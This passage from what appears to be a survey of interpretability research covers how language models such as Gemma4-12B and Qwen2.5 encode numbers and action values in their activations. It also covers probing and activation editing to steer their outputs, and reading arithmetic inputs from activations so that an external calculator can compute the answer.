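Gemma writes 52 as two tokens, 5 and 2. To choose a digit, its output step computes ten scores, one per digit, and only the differences between them matter. Ten scores have nine independent differences, so the output step can distinguish digits along only nine directions. Juan and colleagues used this to split the 22 directions into 9 that affect the digit scores and 13 that have no direct effect on them.

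The 13 hidden directions still carried the number. After aligning the four conditions with each other, the researchers identified a result from its position along these directions 75.5% of the time, choosing among 20 values they had not used for the alignment. Random sets of 13 directions that were also hidden from the digit scores gave 38.3%, and guessing gives 5%.

Yet swapping along the hidden directions seemed to have little effect. When the two answers began with different digits, swapping only the nine visible directions gave the new first digit a probability of 94.7%. Swapping only the 13 hidden ones gave it 14.0%, and produced the other problem's full answer in 3 to 6% of cases.

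The researchers tested what the hidden directions do by combining values from two problems whose answers share a first digit. Suppose the model is about to answer 31. They set the visible directions to their values from a problem with the answer 52 and the hidden directions to their values from a problem with the answer 57.

| Source of the visible directions | Source of the hidden directions | Result |
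|---|---|---|
| 52 | 52 | 52 in 79.9% of cases |
| 52 | 57 | 57 in 69.2% of cases, 52 in 3.7% |
| 52 | An unrelated number | 57 in 8.9% of cases |

The numbers in the table cover all the pairs the researchers tested. The probability of the shared first digit was about 96% in both of the first two rows, so the swap changed the next digit without affecting the one being written. In a separate test, they supplied the first digit and looked only at the next one. The model's top choice was the digit from the hidden directions in 77.6% of cases.

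The edit reached the second digit through attention. The researchers made no further changes after the first digit, but later layers at the edited position had already stored information that depended on the edit. At the next position, the edit had almost no effect on the digit scores at layer 44. The effect appeared at layer 45, where attention read that stored information.

The hidden directions carry information about the whole number, so the two sets of directions are not separate stores for the first and second digits. They are also not specific to arithmetic, since the model's activations had a similar arrangement along the same directions when it only had to repeat a number.

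Juan and colleagues found the same pattern in Ministral-3-14B, though with less control over the output. When both sets of directions came from the same number, the model wrote that number 28.6% of the time. When the hidden directions came from a second number with the same first digit, it wrote the second number 31.3% of the time.

#### What a test of only the next token would miss

The test has to let the model write its whole answer. Suppose a probe reads a two-digit answer from the hidden directions. A researcher who swaps activations along those directions and checks only the next token will find almost no effect and may conclude that the model doesn't use the number. The logit lens would also miss the number, because it applies the same output step.

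In the written reasoning studied in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, replacing an activation greatly changed which candidate answer the model mentioned next but had little effect on its final answer. A test should therefore measure the output that the claim is about.

Models also differ in how early they prepare later digits. Baeumel and colleagues could barely read the last digit of a three-digit sum in the older Gemma-7B at the position that produces the first digit. Gemma4-12B had only two digits to prepare, so the difference may come from the task as well as the model.

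#### Waves that are visible but control little

Gemma4-12B's activations show clear decimal waves, but the 11 most wave-like of its 22 directions recover only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% for the most wave-like directions in Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma's other 11 directions recover only about 7% by themselves, so the full effect requires both sets.

A more direct test showed the same difference between the models. Setting the waves to a chosen value made that value the model's top prediction in 52% of cases in Llama, but only about 5% in Gemma. A wave probe that reads integers well in both models would therefore be useful for controlling predictions only in Llama.

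### Agents that pass over the better move

Arithmetic answers depend directly on numbers, but an agent, a model that acts step by step in an environment, also has to turn numbers into choices. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models navigate a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles. At each step, a model saw the four neighboring cells and a record of everything it had seen so far, then had to choose a direction.

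The value of a move was the negative of the remaining distance to the goal after making it. The researchers computed this distance using what the model had seen, treating unexplored cells as free. They trained a linear probe on 1,200 maps to predict the values of all four moves from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

| Model | Probe ranks the best move first (%) | Model chooses the best move (%) | Probe right and model wrong (%) |
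|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.9 | 41.4 | 58.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.7 | 62.3 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98.2 | 64.2 | 34.2 |

When the probe was right, the three models chose the best move only 40%, 62% and 65% of the time. In at most 1.8% of decisions, the probe was wrong but the model still chose the best move. The smallest model often went back and forth between the same cells and reached the goal on only 12.6% of maps.

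A second probe read the distance from each grid cell to the goal. Counting rows and columns to the goal gives the wrong distance when a known obstacle forces a detour. The probe was much more accurate than this count on such cells, so it detected more than the goal's location.

This doesn't quite prove that the models computed the distances. Other probes recovered all 25 cells of the map from the same activations 72 to 80% of the time, so the distance probes may have done part of the calculation themselves. Probing an untrained copy of the model would help to check whether they did.

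#### Editing the values

Pushing the activations along the probe's directions, by the amount that should produce the desired readout, hardly affected the models' choices. Larger pushes helped at some layers but not consistently.

Luo and colleagues then estimated how activations naturally change when the values change. They compared pairs of prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and used ridge regression to predict the change in the activation from the change in the values. Adding the predicted change moved the models' preferences toward the better move much more consistently, especially in later layers. Random edits of the same size and edits from shuffled training data did not consistently move preferences that way.

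This fits the birth-year result. When predicting a single value, this regression gives a direction proportional to the covariance between the activation and the value. A ridge probe approaches the same direction as its penalty grows, but with a light penalty it can give a quite different direction.

The researchers also used the probe to pick a move during a run and the learned edit to push the model toward it. On 100 new maps, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, GPT-OSS-20B's from 58% to 64% and Qwen2.5-32B's from 59% to 68%. The two smaller gains are only six and nine maps, so chance could explain much of them. The system also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the legal move the probe scored highest, which may have contributed to the gains.

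The gap was similar in a simulated online shop, where the value of clicking on a product was the average reward over 40 sampled continuations. In 40 to 44% of decisions, the probe gave the better product a higher score but the model chose a worse one. The opposite happened in 8 to 13%. The edits raised the average reward by 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Passing the numbers to a calculator

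A number read from a model's activations can be useful even if the model handles it badly. Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2025), in *Improving Rule-based Reasoning in LLMs using Neurosymbolic Representations*, read the inputs of arithmetic problems from Llama 3.1 8B's activations and computed the answers with ordinary code. The method has four steps.

1. At layer 17, a linear encoder turns the activation at the last token of the prompt into a vector that describes the problem.
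2. The system reads the digits of both numbers and the type of operation from this vector.
3. A Python function computes the exact result.
4. A linear decoder turns the result into an activation, and the system averages it with the model's own. The model then writes the answer.

The description has a fixed format. Every digit and every decimal place has its own vector, and an operation called binding, written ⊛, combines two vectors into one. The number 842 becomes

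hundreds ⊛ 8 + tens ⊛ 4 + ones ⊛ 2.

To read the tens digit, the system reverses the binding with "tens" and finds the digit whose vector is most similar to the result.

The encoder misread 1.5% of hundreds digits, 2.0% of tens digits and 1.0% of units digits. If these errors were independent, it would get all six digits of two numbers right about 91% of the time.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the operations. The multiplication and least-common-multiple problems required only the last three digits of the result.

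| Operation | Model alone | With step-by-step reasoning | With the calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.0 | 20.0 | 97.5 |
| Remainder after division | 57.0 | 74.0 | 98.0 |
| Greatest common divisor | 62.8 | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| Least common multiple | 2.0 | 9.0 | 88.2 |
| Remainder of a square | 3.0 | 22.0 | 65.3 |

The multiplication score is higher than 91%, so the reading errors must be concentrated in certain problems. The Python code makes no mistakes, so the lower scores must come from reading the problem or from putting the result back into the model. Dhanraj and Eliasmith suspect that a single edit at one layer is not enough for the harder operations.

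Putting the result back into the model required more training, because the first decoder had learned only to reconstruct activations from descriptions of problems, and the later layers normally receive an activation that describes a problem, not its solution. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the decoder until the model wrote the correct answers, while keeping the model's own weights fixed.

The system intervenes only if the operation it detects is similar enough to one from its training. That training did not include addition or whole-number division, and accuracy on them fell only slightly, from 100% to 99.7% for addition and from 99% to 98.1% for whole-number division.

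For questions this simple, a program could take the numbers directly from the text. Reading them from activations is more promising when they appear only in a picture or when the wording varies too much for fixed rules. The original encoder, which reads a single token, also struggles with varied wording. In *Scalable Neurosymbolic LLM Reasoning via Multi-Token Encoding*, Dhanraj and Eliasmith (2026) replace this encoder with a transformer that reads several activations.

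A simpler design skips the last step and returns the calculator's result directly. *Arithmetic Without Numbers*, a 2026 draft by the independent author Videla, reports that this worked well with a frozen Llama 3.1 8B. It also reports that writing corrected values back into the activations was no more accurate than correcting the output tokens, and disturbed the model's other behavior more.
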